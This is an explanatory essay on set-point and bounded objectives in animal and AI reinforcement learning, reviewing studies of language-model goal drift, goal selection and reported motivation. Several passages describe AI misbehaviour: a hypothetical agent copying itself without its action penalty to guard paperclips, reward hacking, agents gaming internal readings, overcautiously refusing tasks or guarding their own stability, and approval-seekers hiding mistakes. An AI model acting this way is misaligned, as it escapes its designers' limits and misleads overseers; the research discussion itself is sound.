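| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If energy and water are equally easy to find, the animal should look for energy first. After six units of energy, its two shortages are equal, and it can alternate between energy and water until both shortages are gone. Its priorities change with its shortages, even though the weights stay the same. The last row shows the penalty for excess. One unit beyond the set point raises drive from 0 to 1, and a second would raise it from 1 to 4, a reward of −3.

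The same rule applies to the size of a meal. For an animal that is 8 units short of energy, a meal of 8 units gives a reward of 64. A meal of 16 units leaves it 8 units over, so the reward is zero, and a meal of 20 units gives a reward of −80. Keramati and Gutkin contrast this with earlier models that multiplied the size of an outcome by the animal's level of need, so that a bigger meal was always better.

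With plain squares, each need counts separately, so a unit of water is worth 3 to this animal however hungry it is. But real needs interfere with each other. Hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, for example, and a lack of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus. Keramati and Gutkin reproduce this by making n larger than m and m larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single shortage still counts as its square, but the unit of water is worth only about 0.12 while the animal is 8 units short of energy, and 3 once it has eaten.

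### Why this kind of reward needs discounting

If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal whose drive falls from 68 to zero gets a total reward of 68 whether it takes an hour or a month, even if its drive rises to 500 on the way, so it has no reason to hurry or to avoid danger.

Discounting fixes this. For a path that ends at the set point, with a discount factor γ below 1, Keramati and Gutkin prove that

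discounted total reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted total drive

Because the starting drive is fixed, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps drive lowest over time. This is a proposed reason why animals discount the future at all.

Discounting is necessary here, at least if the reward is the fall in drive, although it seemed like a human habit that an engineer could leave out when an agent has several deadlines. An engineer who wants to avoid discounting could instead penalise the agent for its current drive at every step of a task with a fixed end, so that time spent away from the set point directly lowers its total reward.

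### Answering Hull's critics

Combining drive with learning also accounts for the facts that troubled Hull. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves before the injection. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to normal afterwards. Money and other signals similarly gain value by predicting outcomes that reduce drive.

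The proposed explanation for food delivered into a vein is that the brain estimates the fall in drive from taste and smell because it can't wait for digestion. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to press a new key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. The model reproduces this result if untasted water has an estimated value of zero.

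An estimate can also be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin represent very tasty food by adding a bonus T to its reward. When deviations from the set point are squared, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the nutritional content of each portion. If T is 6 and K is 1, the agent maintains a level 3 units too high. An artificial agent could likewise overshoot its target for as long as a faulty sensor overstates how much each action helps.

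Most of this evidence comes from simulations that match published results, but the theory also makes new predictions, such as a brief burst of effort when each portion suddenly shrinks. In later work, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to eating over longer periods. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge two large limits. They assumed that set points never change, and their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated quantity, which leaves out company and novelty.

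### Set points for careers and money

Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, try to remove the second limit. They start from what they call the reward paradox. A program that learns to play a video game receives the game's points as reward, but an animal in nature receives no points. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, so the animal has to work out for itself how good the apple is.

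Their solution is that people and animals value things by how much closer those things bring them to their goals, on several dimensions at once. Some dimensions are bodily, such as hunger and thirst, and others are learned, such as financial stability, physical health or moral worth. A school student who wants to become a lawyer picks that goal and then favours whatever brings it closer, such as studying for the exams that lead to law school. She doesn't compare every possible future, because that would take far too much computation.

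Juechems and Summerfield's most direct evidence is their own experiment, in which people ran a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. On each turn, participants chose between offers of different numbers of the two animals, and their earnings depended on whichever species they had fewer of. They gave about equal weight to the size of the offers and to the existing imbalance in the zoo. Activity in the vmPFC, the region that tracked how full the net was in the fishing game, followed how much each choice restored the balance. However, participants earned more by keeping the species balanced, so the experiment shows that people can keep two quantities level but doesn't show that they want to. Juechems and Summerfield also concede that both species were ultimately converted into money.

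Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. A 1997 study found that New York taxi drivers tended to work until they had earned a certain amount, so they went home early on days when customers were plentiful. A set point for daily income would explain this, but so would fatigue if busy days are more tiring.

Birds take more risks foraging at dusk, when they need enough energy to survive a cold night. Juechems and Summerfield count this as support, and it does suggest a target, but it doesn't fit squared deviations. Suppose a bird is 10 units short and will survive only if it gets within 3 units of its target. A safe bush gives it 4 units, and a risky one gives it 8 or nothing with equal chances. The safe bush leaves a drive of 36 and the risky one an average of 52, so a bird that minimized expected drive would choose the safe bush and die. Keramati and Gutkin present risk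 aversion as a strength of their model, and it usually is, because rare large deviations are dangerous. But when an agent's outcome depends on reaching a threshold, its drive function needs to include that threshold.

Juechems and Summerfield don't claim that distance to a goal explains everything. Animals will drink saccharin solution, which has no nutritional value, and people take another bite of dessert when they are full. The theory also doesn't explain where goals come from. If something is valuable because it serves a goal, it would be circular to explain the goal by its value. They suggest that some goals serve more basic ones and that others come from friends or advertising, but admit that they don't know how people set goals.

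### The case for bounded objectives in AI

The designer of an artificial agent can supply its goals, and the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas thinks many of them should have a best level. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) argues that AI researchers too often train agents to maximize quantities without limit, even though nearly every biological need can be overfilled. Too much food, for example, harms an animal directly, even if the animal neglects nothing else while eating.

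Bounded objectives should help in three ways. An agent gains nothing from exceeding its target, so it has no motive to take resources that others need. Each objective can contribute only a limited amount, so the agent has less to gain from extreme actions. Tasks can also end. An agent that has to make 100 paperclips can stop at 100 if its other goals are also near their targets, whereas an agent that maximizes paperclips never finishes.

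Squared deviations also favour balance between goals, as they did for the storeroom robot. A large surplus of food can't make up for a lack of water, because the surplus is also penalised.

Some objectives, such as profit, have no obvious best level. For these, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, in which each unit counts for less than the one before. If an agent values its coins by adding the square root of the number of gold coins to the square root of the number of silver coins, 16 gold and no silver are worth 4, while eight of each are worth about 5.7. This encourages balance but doesn't give the agent a stopping point, because another coin always adds some value.

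### What trained agents did

Pihlakas built a set of small test environments to find out whether agents can learn such objectives. In the November 2025 version, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid in episodes of 400 steps. One basic environment rewards it for eating as much as possible. In others, it must keep food, or both food and drink, within a healthy range, and is penalized for too little or too much. The agent can observe its own internal levels. The harder environments add gold and silver coins to collect, food that stops growing back if the agent eats it too fast, or a second agent that needs the same food.

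Pihlakas trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three types of neural network. Each agent trained for about a million steps, and the layout of the grid changed between episodes. For comparison, Pihlakas also tested an agent that acted at random and one that followed hand-written rules. The table gives average scores. For the trained agents, it shows the best of the nine configurations in each environment.

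| What the agent has to do | Random agent | Best trained agent | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.90 |
| Keep food at a healthy level | −90.75 | −90.68 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink at healthy levels | −181.76 | −182.10 | 16.12 |
| The same, while collecting gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | 16.82 |
| Eat without exhausting food that regrows | 9.04 | 4.67 | 0.64 |

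DQN agents learned to maximize food almost perfectly. When they had to hold food at a level, they and every other trained agent did about as badly as an agent that moved at random. A few hand-written rules solved the task, so it was possible. The same algorithm had found food easily in the first environment, so finding it wasn't the main difficulty. When the layout never changed, the best agent improved to −72.91, still far below the rules' score.

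When the food could regrow, the random agent did best because it took a while to find any, which gave the food time to spread. The hand-written rules did worst of the three because they included nothing about conserving the food.

Set-point goals may still be learnable despite these results, since a different reward or a longer training period might have helped. The averages combine penalties for eating too much and too little, so it's unclear from them which mistake the agents made. The environment gave a small immediate reward for eating, even when the agent was trying to hold a level, and this may have taught the agents to eat first and be penalized later.

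In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to reach a target total reward. The agent chooses its actions using a running total of its rewards, called its stock. They tested it on a four-by-four grid where one corner gave a reward of 2 and another a reward of −1. With a target of 7, the agent collected 6.95 on average, and with a target of 3, it collected 3.00. The same trained agent could reach either target because changing its starting stock changes how much reward it has to collect.

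The researchers found it essential to vary the starting stock during training, so that the agent experienced many distances from its target. This may also help people who train agents on Pihlakas's environments, but reaching a total once is easier than holding a level for 400 steps while the body uses up food. Language models also have trouble holding levels. In later tests called BioBlue, some began to maximize quantities they were supposed to keep steady.

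An animal that has eaten too much doesn't usually work to make itself hungry again, so Ávila Pires and colleagues also describe a version that penalises only shortages. Suppose the storeroom robot has to keep 20 boxes of gloves on a shelf and the supplier sends 30. With a penalty for both shortages and excess, the robot could improve its score by throwing ten boxes away. With a penalty only for shortages, throwing them away wouldn't improve its score, but neither would refusing the next delivery.

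### An architecture built on internal levels

*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, April 2026) proposes basing an agent's whole design on set points. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state. In this framework, an artificial agent monitors quantities such as its energy, temperature, motor strain and uncertainty, each with a preferred range.

The agent has three modules. A homeostatic module keeps the quantities within their ranges, an allostatic module predicts threats to them, and an enactive module explores in order to learn. Each module scores the possible actions, and the agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum of scores. The three weights add up to 1 and change with the situation, with exploration weighted most when the agent is safe and stability weighted most when it is in trouble. This design resembles the survival agent that learned its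 own weights, except that Candia-Rivera doesn't specify how to calculate the weights.

One proposed use is an assistant for people with dementia. It monitors, among other things, how confused and how engaged the user seems. If it predicts that the next step of a task will confuse the user more, it simplifies its instructions, slows down or drops the task. Its set points describe the user's condition more than its own, which seems safer than an assistant that mainly protects itself.

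Nobody has tested the framework as a whole. Candia-Rivera calls it conceptual and proposes comparing the full agent with versions that have only one or two of the modules. The full agent should do better than all of these versions on tasks that combine sudden disturbances, changing conditions and exploration that uses up resources. If it doesn't, the modules may still be useful, but there is little reason to combine them in this way.

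The mathematics also offers less protection than the text suggests. In one formula, the agent's reward is

reward = task reward − λ × cost of internal deviations

With any fixed λ, a large enough task reward will compensate for severe internal instability, although Candia-Rivera writes that the penalty may prevent this. For example, if λ is 1 and the deviations carry a penalty of 50, a task with a reward of 60 is still worth doing. Only a separate rule that forbids certain states, which the framework also mentions, would prevent this.

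Candia-Rivera also warns that an agent may learn to improve its internal readings instead of helping the user. It may refuse too many tasks because it treats uncertainty as a penalty, or protect its own stability at the user's expense. Candia-Rivera therefore recommends regular audits and limits on the internal signals.

### Where set points fail

Someone has to choose the set points, and a good level one day may be a bad one the next. Twenty boxes of gloves may be plenty in an ordinary week and far too few during an epidemic. A higher-level goal could raise the target, as in Powers's hierarchy, but then the agent needs a reliable way to judge how much is enough. Set points could also adapt to experience, but Keramati and Gutkin suggest that such adaptation could explain drug tolerance and addiction, in which the level a person wants keeps rising.

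Goals with set points still need weights. In the basic MGPM, counting items instead of shelves made restocking 20 times as important. With squared deviations, the same change makes it 400 times as important, so the designer has to make a larger correction.

A more serious problem is that an agent can hold a level steady by controlling its surroundings. When an outcome is uncertain, the expected squared deviation has two parts:

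expected squared deviation = (average gap)² + variance

Suppose nurses take gloves at irregular times, so that half of all days end with 17 boxes on the shelf and half with 23. The average is 20, but the expected squared deviation from 20 is 9. The robot could reduce this to zero by locking the cupboard with 20 boxes inside, but then the nurses would have no gloves.

A powerful agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin could keep acting after the clips are there. It could build a fortress around the bin to raise the chance that they stay there from 99.99 percent to 99.9999 percent. A small penalty for every action might make the fortress not worth building. But the agent could then copy its own program, remove the penalty from the copy, and let the copy build the fortress. Copying a program takes little effort, so the agent might do it despite the penalty.

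One reply is that building a fortress uses up resources and damages other things, and an agent with several goals would consider that damage before it made the copy. Another is that even security has diminishing returns, so a sensible agent would turn to its other goals long before it built a fortress. Both replies depend on what those other goals are. If the harm doesn't affect any of them, the agent has no reason to avoid it, and it may be able to pursue them while the copy works on the fortress.

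A better reply is that the designer specified the wrong task. Whoever asked for 100 paperclips probably wanted to take them away and use them. An agent that only has to deliver 100 clips once has no reason to guard the bin afterwards, though it might still count the clips more often than necessary.

Some tasks can't end this way. A hospital, for example, needs gloves every day. For such a task, the designer could use a wide acceptable range and measure something closer to the purpose, such as how often a nurse reaches for gloves and finds none. Pihlakas plans an environment to study the problem of copies, in which an agent can create two kinds of helper and has to learn that one of them will pursue its objective without limit.

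## How language-model agents handle several goals

The agents that Pihlakas trained couldn't keep a quantity at a set level, but they had to learn the task from rewards alone. A language model can read instructions, and at each step it also reads its own earlier actions. The models in the studies below had no separate feedback loop, importance weights or rule for switching goals, so these studies show how well language models manage goals without explicit regulation.

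### Holding levels and balancing harvests

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave language models four simple text-based tasks. In the first, the model read one internal level and chose how many potatoes to eat, and then a random change raised or lowered the level. The second task had two such levels, each with its own unlimited food. In the third, the model could harvest ten units a step, split between two resources, and each resource was worth less the more of it the model already had. In the fourth, the model harvested potatoes from a field that regrew faster when more potatoes remained. The model read its reward after every action. In the tasks with internal levels, the reward correctly penalised levels that were too high or too low.

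The BioBlue researchers tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer generations. Each model did ten 100-step trials of each task. The researchers graded the results in words on the project's code page, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one level | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
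| Hold two levels | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Balance two harvests | Failed | Failed without a hint to balance, mostly succeeded with one |
| Harvest a field that regrows | Partly failed | Partly failed |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates, because they wanted to illustrate the failures rather than rank the models. In some trials the model did well throughout. In others it did well at first, then began to maximise one quantity and usually didn't recover.

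The starting point varied widely. In the task with two levels, each level changed as follows:

new gap = old gap + amount eaten + random change

A positive gap means the level is above its target. The model couldn't eat a negative amount, so after overeating it could only eat nothing and wait for the level to fall. In one trial, GPT-4o mini was still close to both targets at step 41. It then began eating the second food whether or not it needed any, and finished 227 units too high. In another trial, it was already 287 units too high at step 28. From step 31 it ate 15 units of the second food, then 20, then 25, and kept adding five almost every time until it ate 325 units at step 99.

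By step 100, the second level was 10,984 units above its target and the first was six units below. GPT-4o mini ate six units of the first food and none of the second, which was correct for both. So it could still respond correctly to a gap, at least on some steps.

In the harvesting task, the slide toward one resource could begin almost at once. GPT-4o mini, given a hint to balance, split its first ten units 5–5, then moved through 4–6, 3–7, 2–8 and 1–9 to 0–10, where it stayed for the rest of the trial. It finished with 125 units of one resource and 1,105 of the other. If each resource were worth the square root of its total, like the gold and silver coins in the previous section, the harvest would be worth 44.4, against 49.6 for an even split. An agent that ignores diminishing returns can therefore lose fairly little value even when its behaviour looks extreme, whereas one that overshoots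 a set point by thousands of units fails completely.

### Why the models slid into one objective

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue against the explanation that the models lost track of the instructions as the text grew longer. The whole history fitted into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and the window was far from full when the failures began. The failures also followed recognisable patterns instead of becoming incoherent. The same models could hold a single level for the same 100 steps, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

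A later version of *BioBlue* proposes that the models come to base their actions more on the pattern of their recent actions than on the original instructions. The published sequences fit this well. Continuing the pattern 15, 20, 25 gives 30, and continuing 5–5, 4–6, 3–7 gives 2–8. The hypothesis doesn't explain why models held one level but not two, which the paper leaves as an open question.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that models fall back on unlimited maximisation when they are confused, perhaps because their training added up separate rewards without diminishing returns. The potato-field experiment is evidence against this as a general explanation. In one trial, GPT-4o mini harvested two, three and four potatoes in rotation from step 34 to the end, by which time the field refilled completely even after a harvest of four. A maximiser would have taken at least four every time,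 so the rotation fits better with a model repeating its own pattern.

People have also disagreed about what to call these failures. When the researchers posted their results on the forum LessWrong, they called the failing models "utility monsters". A reader objected that this term normally means a being that gets more utility from each unit of a resource than anyone else does. Pihlakas switched to "runaway optimiser", though that term also implies that the model is optimising something.

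The prompts printed in the paper never state outright that eating too much is harmful. They mention a target and a penalty-free range and include the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards", so the model has to work out the harm from the rewards. Most trials with one level succeeded under similar wording, so the wording is probably not the main cause of the failures, but a clearer prompt would have been a useful comparison.

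In the forum post *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta defend their focus on individual runs. They argue that failures start at different steps and involve different objectives, so an average over ten runs would hide them. This is a good reason to publish the logs, but it doesn't justify leaving out a count of failed trials. Without one, readers who don't go through the raw data can't tell whether a model failed in two trials out of ten or in nine. The post also softens the paper's claim that models maximised one level and neglected the other, saying that this neglect happened only sometimes. That agrees better with the trial in which the first level stayed close to its target.

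### Drifting away from an assigned goal

In BioBlue the models had to pursue two objectives at once. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, instead studied models that should stick to one goal and resist another. They had models manage the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. The system prompt, a model's standing instructions, set its goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals.

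Over 30 simulated quarters, the model read news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = share of budget spent on the right stocks without pressure − share with pressure

If a model spent 80 percent of its budget on the right stocks without pressure and 60 percent with it, the score was 0.2. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per condition.

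When the prompt only stated the goal, models told to maximise profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most. Models told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. When the prompt stressed that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" and told them to ignore the other, drift almost disappeared.

A high score under the simpler prompt isn't clearly a failure. A human manager whose investors complained about pollution might reasonably move some money into cleaner companies. The messages that worked best also appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example by describing how a change of strategy would help pension funds. The score measures how single-minded a model is, so an agent that balanced several legitimate goals well could do badly on it.

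The researchers' other test is easier to interpret because they told the model when to change goals. The model's lasting goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had ten quarters to return to minimising emissions, including by selling the high-emission stocks it had bought.

All four models drifted more after pursuing profits for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and in 240 runs it never returned to buying the wrong stocks. Models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at choosing new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks when nobody pressured it, but it kept more of the old ones after longer profit phases.

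### Testing for lost context

This setup let Arike and colleagues test lost context more directly than BioBlue did. They replaced the whole profit phase with filler text of the same length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the instructions explained little of the drift. Then they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random text. Drift scores rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be affected most.

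This supports the idea that models copy the pattern of their earlier replies, but Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations weren't statistically significant. The random text also makes the drift score misleading, because a model that copies it can't buy or sell anything and so gets the highest score without having adopted another goal.

In a further test, models continued from profit phases that another model had written. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own work. Sonnet, which had never bought the wrong stocks after its own profit phases, sometimes did so after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences weren't significant either, but they led to a larger follow-up study.

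### Inheriting another model's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two were tested with and without extended reasoning, and GPT-4o mini was included for comparison. The study changed the score to depend on the model's current holdings, so a model that corrects itself can return to zero. A portfolio with 70 percent in the right stocks and 30 percent in the wrong ones scores 0.3.

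Under pressure alone, with a prompt that stressed the goal, every newer model showed little or no drift over 30 quarters, while GPT-4o mini did drift. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after a run in which it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally moved even further from the assigned goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully.

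Taking over after a temporary goal was even harder. GPT-4o mini first spent 32 quarters on the temporary goal and ten more after it should have switched, and then the tested model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within the next ten quarters. The other models mostly invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, the same mistake Arike and colleagues found in earlier models.

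Unclear instructions caused part of this mistake. GPT-5-mini left some drift uncorrected until the researchers told it explicitly that its available budget included the stocks it already held. This clarification made little difference for most other models.

Models can also keep pursuing an old goal after being given a new one. In another experiment, the researchers changed the system prompt after 15 quarters, from maximising profits to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profits. With reasoning, Claude usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. An agent that keeps its goal under pressure may therefore be copying its own past behaviour rather than following its instructions, which would be hard to detect until the instructions change.

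One experiment tested whether drift simply reflects how much priority a model gives its system prompt, by putting one goal in the system prompt and an opposing goal in a user message. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it was one of the models most prone to drift. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, although they resisted ordinary pressure well. Prioritizing the system prompt over the user and sticking to a goal seem to be partly separate abilities.

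Models drifted less in a second environment, a simulated emergency room where they had to keep a queue of patients in order. Most returned to the assigned order even after taking over from GPT-4o mini, though the task was simpler, with fewer tools and possible actions. Low drift is good only if the assigned goal is good, and here the goal was to see insured patients first. The competing pressure was to see the sickest first, and critical patients had a 20 percent chance of dying at each step. A model with a perfect score let sicker patients wait because they had no insurance.

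### Choosing goals freely

In these experiments a researcher supplied the goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares models with 175 people when both choose their own goals. On each turn of a game, the player picks one of six potions to brew, chooses two or four ingredients in order, and learns whether the potion worked. Some recipes help with others. After a short practice, players had 144 free turns and then a test on all six potions. Nobody told the human players about the test beforehand or paid them extra for learning recipes.

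The researchers ran five models 50 times each: GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. The table gives averages. Goal variety is the entropy of a player's choices, which is 0 for someone who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for someone who picks all six equally often.

| Player | Success on free turns | Success on the surprise test | Picked the same potion as last turn | Goal variety |
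|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

People failed often while they explored, but learned most of the recipes. GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and brewed it repeatedly. Its median test score was 17 percent, about what a player would get for knowing one recipe out of six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the first potion on the list in every run and kept trying to brew potions it couldn't make. Unlike the other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro explored widely and learned nearly all the recipes.

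Prompting changed these habits only a little. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its success on free turns to 99 percent, but it still repeated its last potion 98 percent of the time and scored only 32 percent on the test. Qwen3 32B gained more, doubling its test score to 38 percent. Telling models to act like the university students in the original study barely changed the test scores of GPT-5 and Qwen3.

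The theme of the game mattered more for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing potions with acrobatic moves while keeping the game's structure raised its success on free turns from 7 to 45 percent, so its low score in the original game did not reflect a fixed limit on its ability.

Molinaro and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.4 on the online platform that people had used, and the results didn't change their conclusions. They also gave the five main models the fishing game that Holton and colleagues had used to study commitment. Most of the models differed from people in how long they persisted with a goal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the most similar to people.

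Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's behavior as reward hacking, meaning that it exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. That seems a little harsh, because nobody had asked it to learn all the recipes, and repeating a potion that works is the best way to succeed on every turn. The results reflect a difference in what models tend to do when left to choose more than a lack of ability. The comparison of variety is also uneven, since 50 runs of one model are naturally more alike than 175 different people. Still, a model that is allowed to choose what to work on may not explore as a person would.

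### Does reported motivation track behaviour?

A supervisor might try to spot such tendencies by asking the model about its priorities. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all older than most of the models in the potion game.

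The answers were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between the two sets of ratings when the researchers asked twice. Models rated coding tasks high and tasks like counting to a billion low, and a task's category accounted for 68 percent of the variation.

Ratings also predicted behaviour to some extent. When a model chose the same task twice over an alternative, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average. Ratings given before a task correlated with the quality of the work (0.33) and with apparent effort (0.31), both as judged by another language model. The ratings therefore account for about 11 percent of the variation in quality.

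The tasks themselves could produce much of this relationship. Counting to a billion sounds tedious and is impossible to finish in one answer, so a model will rate it low and do it badly even if the rating doesn't affect the work. A better test would compare ratings and performance on the same task.

The researchers came closer to this by adding a sentence before the task. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference lowered its reported motivation, its effort and the quality of its work. Promising it $1,000 raised its reported motivation and made it more likely to choose the task, but sentences meant to motivate didn't consistently improve the work. The discouraging sentence included the words "no point in trying hard", which the model may have treated as an instruction. If so, its reports and behaviour could have changed together without one causing the other.

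In the trading experiment, Arike and colleagues asked models at the end of a run what their goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did in most runs, in line with their drift scores. Asking a model about its goal could therefore be a simple way to detect drift, but it wouldn't catch the newer models that recognised the right goal and still kept the wrong stocks.

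Neither study tested whether a model's reported motivation changes with its progress and the time left, as a person's does in the MGPM. Nahum and colleagues asked for ratings before and after a task, but didn't vary how much work remained or how long the model had to finish it.

### What explicit regulation could add

A separate controller could easily prevent some of these failures. In the BioBlue task with two levels, a short program could set the amount eaten for each level to the exact shortfall, or to zero if there is none. No level would then end a step below its target by more than that step's random change, which was at most seven units in the published examples. A run of upward changes could still push a level too high for a while, but eating would never raise it to 10,984 units above the target. The language model could do the rest of the job.

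The controller could give a trading agent reminders like those Wang and colleagues propose for programming agents. It would show the model the share of its portfolio in the wrong stocks until that share reached zero, without relying on the model to track unfinished sales. Such reminders could plausibly help, since explicit prompts have helped and GPT-4o mini drifted less after it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the model could still ignore them.

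In the potion game, an agent with the goal of learning all six recipes could stop working on each potion once it had mastered the recipe. Many people adopted a goal like this without being asked. An engineer would have to give the agent this goal or some reason to adopt it.

None of these experiments included an agent with explicit goal regulation, so they can't show that one would do better. They show failures that regulation might fix, though the need for it varies a lot between models. GPT-5.1 recovered from inherited drift and Gemini 2.5 Pro explored well, both without a controller. A controller could also fail in new ways. If it relied on the language model to judge how important each goal was, a persuasive email could change those judgments instead of changing the action directly.

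A fair test would run the same model with and without a controller on tasks where the right priorities change partway through. It would have to count two kinds of error: keeping an old priority after a real change and dropping a good one under pressure. The drift scores mostly measure the second kind, so an agent that never changed its priorities could do well on many drift tests.

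## Whether competing goals would make an agent safer

In two 2017 papers, Muraven argued that a single goal is dangerous because nothing restrains it, and that an agent with many conflicting goals would be safer. This is nearly the opposite of drift scoring, in which an agent scores well by sticking to one goal whatever else comes up.

### Muraven's argument

In Muraven's account, people hold many independent goals. *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* sorts human motives into five broad groups: morality and spirituality, personal growth, avoiding harm, relationships, and competence. Independent goals often conflict. Someone who wants both to explore and to stay safe can look for a compromise, but no choice fully satisfies both wishes.

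Conflict between goals is supposed to keep any one of them from taking over. While a person works on one goal, the others go unmet, and under the fatigue rule the person gradually loses the ability to suppress them. Control therefore keeps passing from one goal to another, in what Muraven calls an "unstable equilibrium". As evidence, he points out that people rarely pursue one thing without limit.

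Muraven concludes that an agent built the same way would be stable, and that its aims would be close to human ones because it would start from human goals. A badly described goal would do limited harm because it would be one of many. Engineers would have to specify only the top-level goals, and the agent would discover the lower ones by exploring. Muraven accepts that the agent would be easily distracted, quick to give up and less efficient.

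*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case from biology. A proxy is a stand-in for what matters, and an agent that pursues a proxy too hard can harm the thing it stands for. The paper treats human goals as proxies for evolutionary fitness and argues that they serve fitness better in balance than when one dominates.

Their article is a short commentary without new data, and the same view of the brain can support a less reassuring conclusion. *Selection processes for subagents* suggests that if brains contain several agents that each pursue a proxy, this may be part of the reason people's aims differ from evolution's. A balanced set of proxies can still miss the original aim. For example, a couple can balance work, friends and travel without being obsessed with any of them, and still have no descendants.

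The argument that an agent with human goals would behave helpfully is also weak. Muraven's list of goals includes dominance, under relationships, and gaining control and resources, under competence. Sharing a goal like these can put people in conflict, as when two people both want to run the same company. An agent with a human desire for control would want control for itself.

### Goals that develop

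Muraven's later post, *Creating Complex Goals*, summarises his 2025 preprint on how complex goals arise. It treats goals as agents that compete to direct behaviour. For example, a baby wants its caregiver close but also wants to explore. It can't explore in the caregiver's arms, and it misses the caregiver when it is on the floor, so it could keep switching between the two without ever satisfying both goals. The baby stops switching when it discovers that the caregiver's smile from across the room is reassuring enough. Seeking smiles then becomes a goal in its own right, and over the years similar solutions lead to goals such as praise, good grades and social acceptance.

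An artificial agent could develop in the same way from a few concrete, measurable goals. If one of them is human approval, Muraven expects the mature agent to keep responding to human feedback. Engineers would not have to write down an abstract goal like "help others", but they could not be sure which goals would develop. Muraven describes the process as chaotic and says the agent would need good parents and a supportive environment.

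The baby's smiles replace physical contact because they satisfy the need with less effort. The same process could make an agent less safe, since one designed to seek approval may hide its mistakes if that takes less effort than avoiding them.

Since some agents would develop goals that others object to, Muraven suggests creating many agents with different goals so that they restrain each other, as people do in a society. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also recommend having AI systems with different objectives. Readers of Muraven's post replied that competition between minds also leads to civil strife and war, and that a society of advanced agents would soon crowd out humans. They added that even people tend to develop warped goals as they become freer of social constraints.

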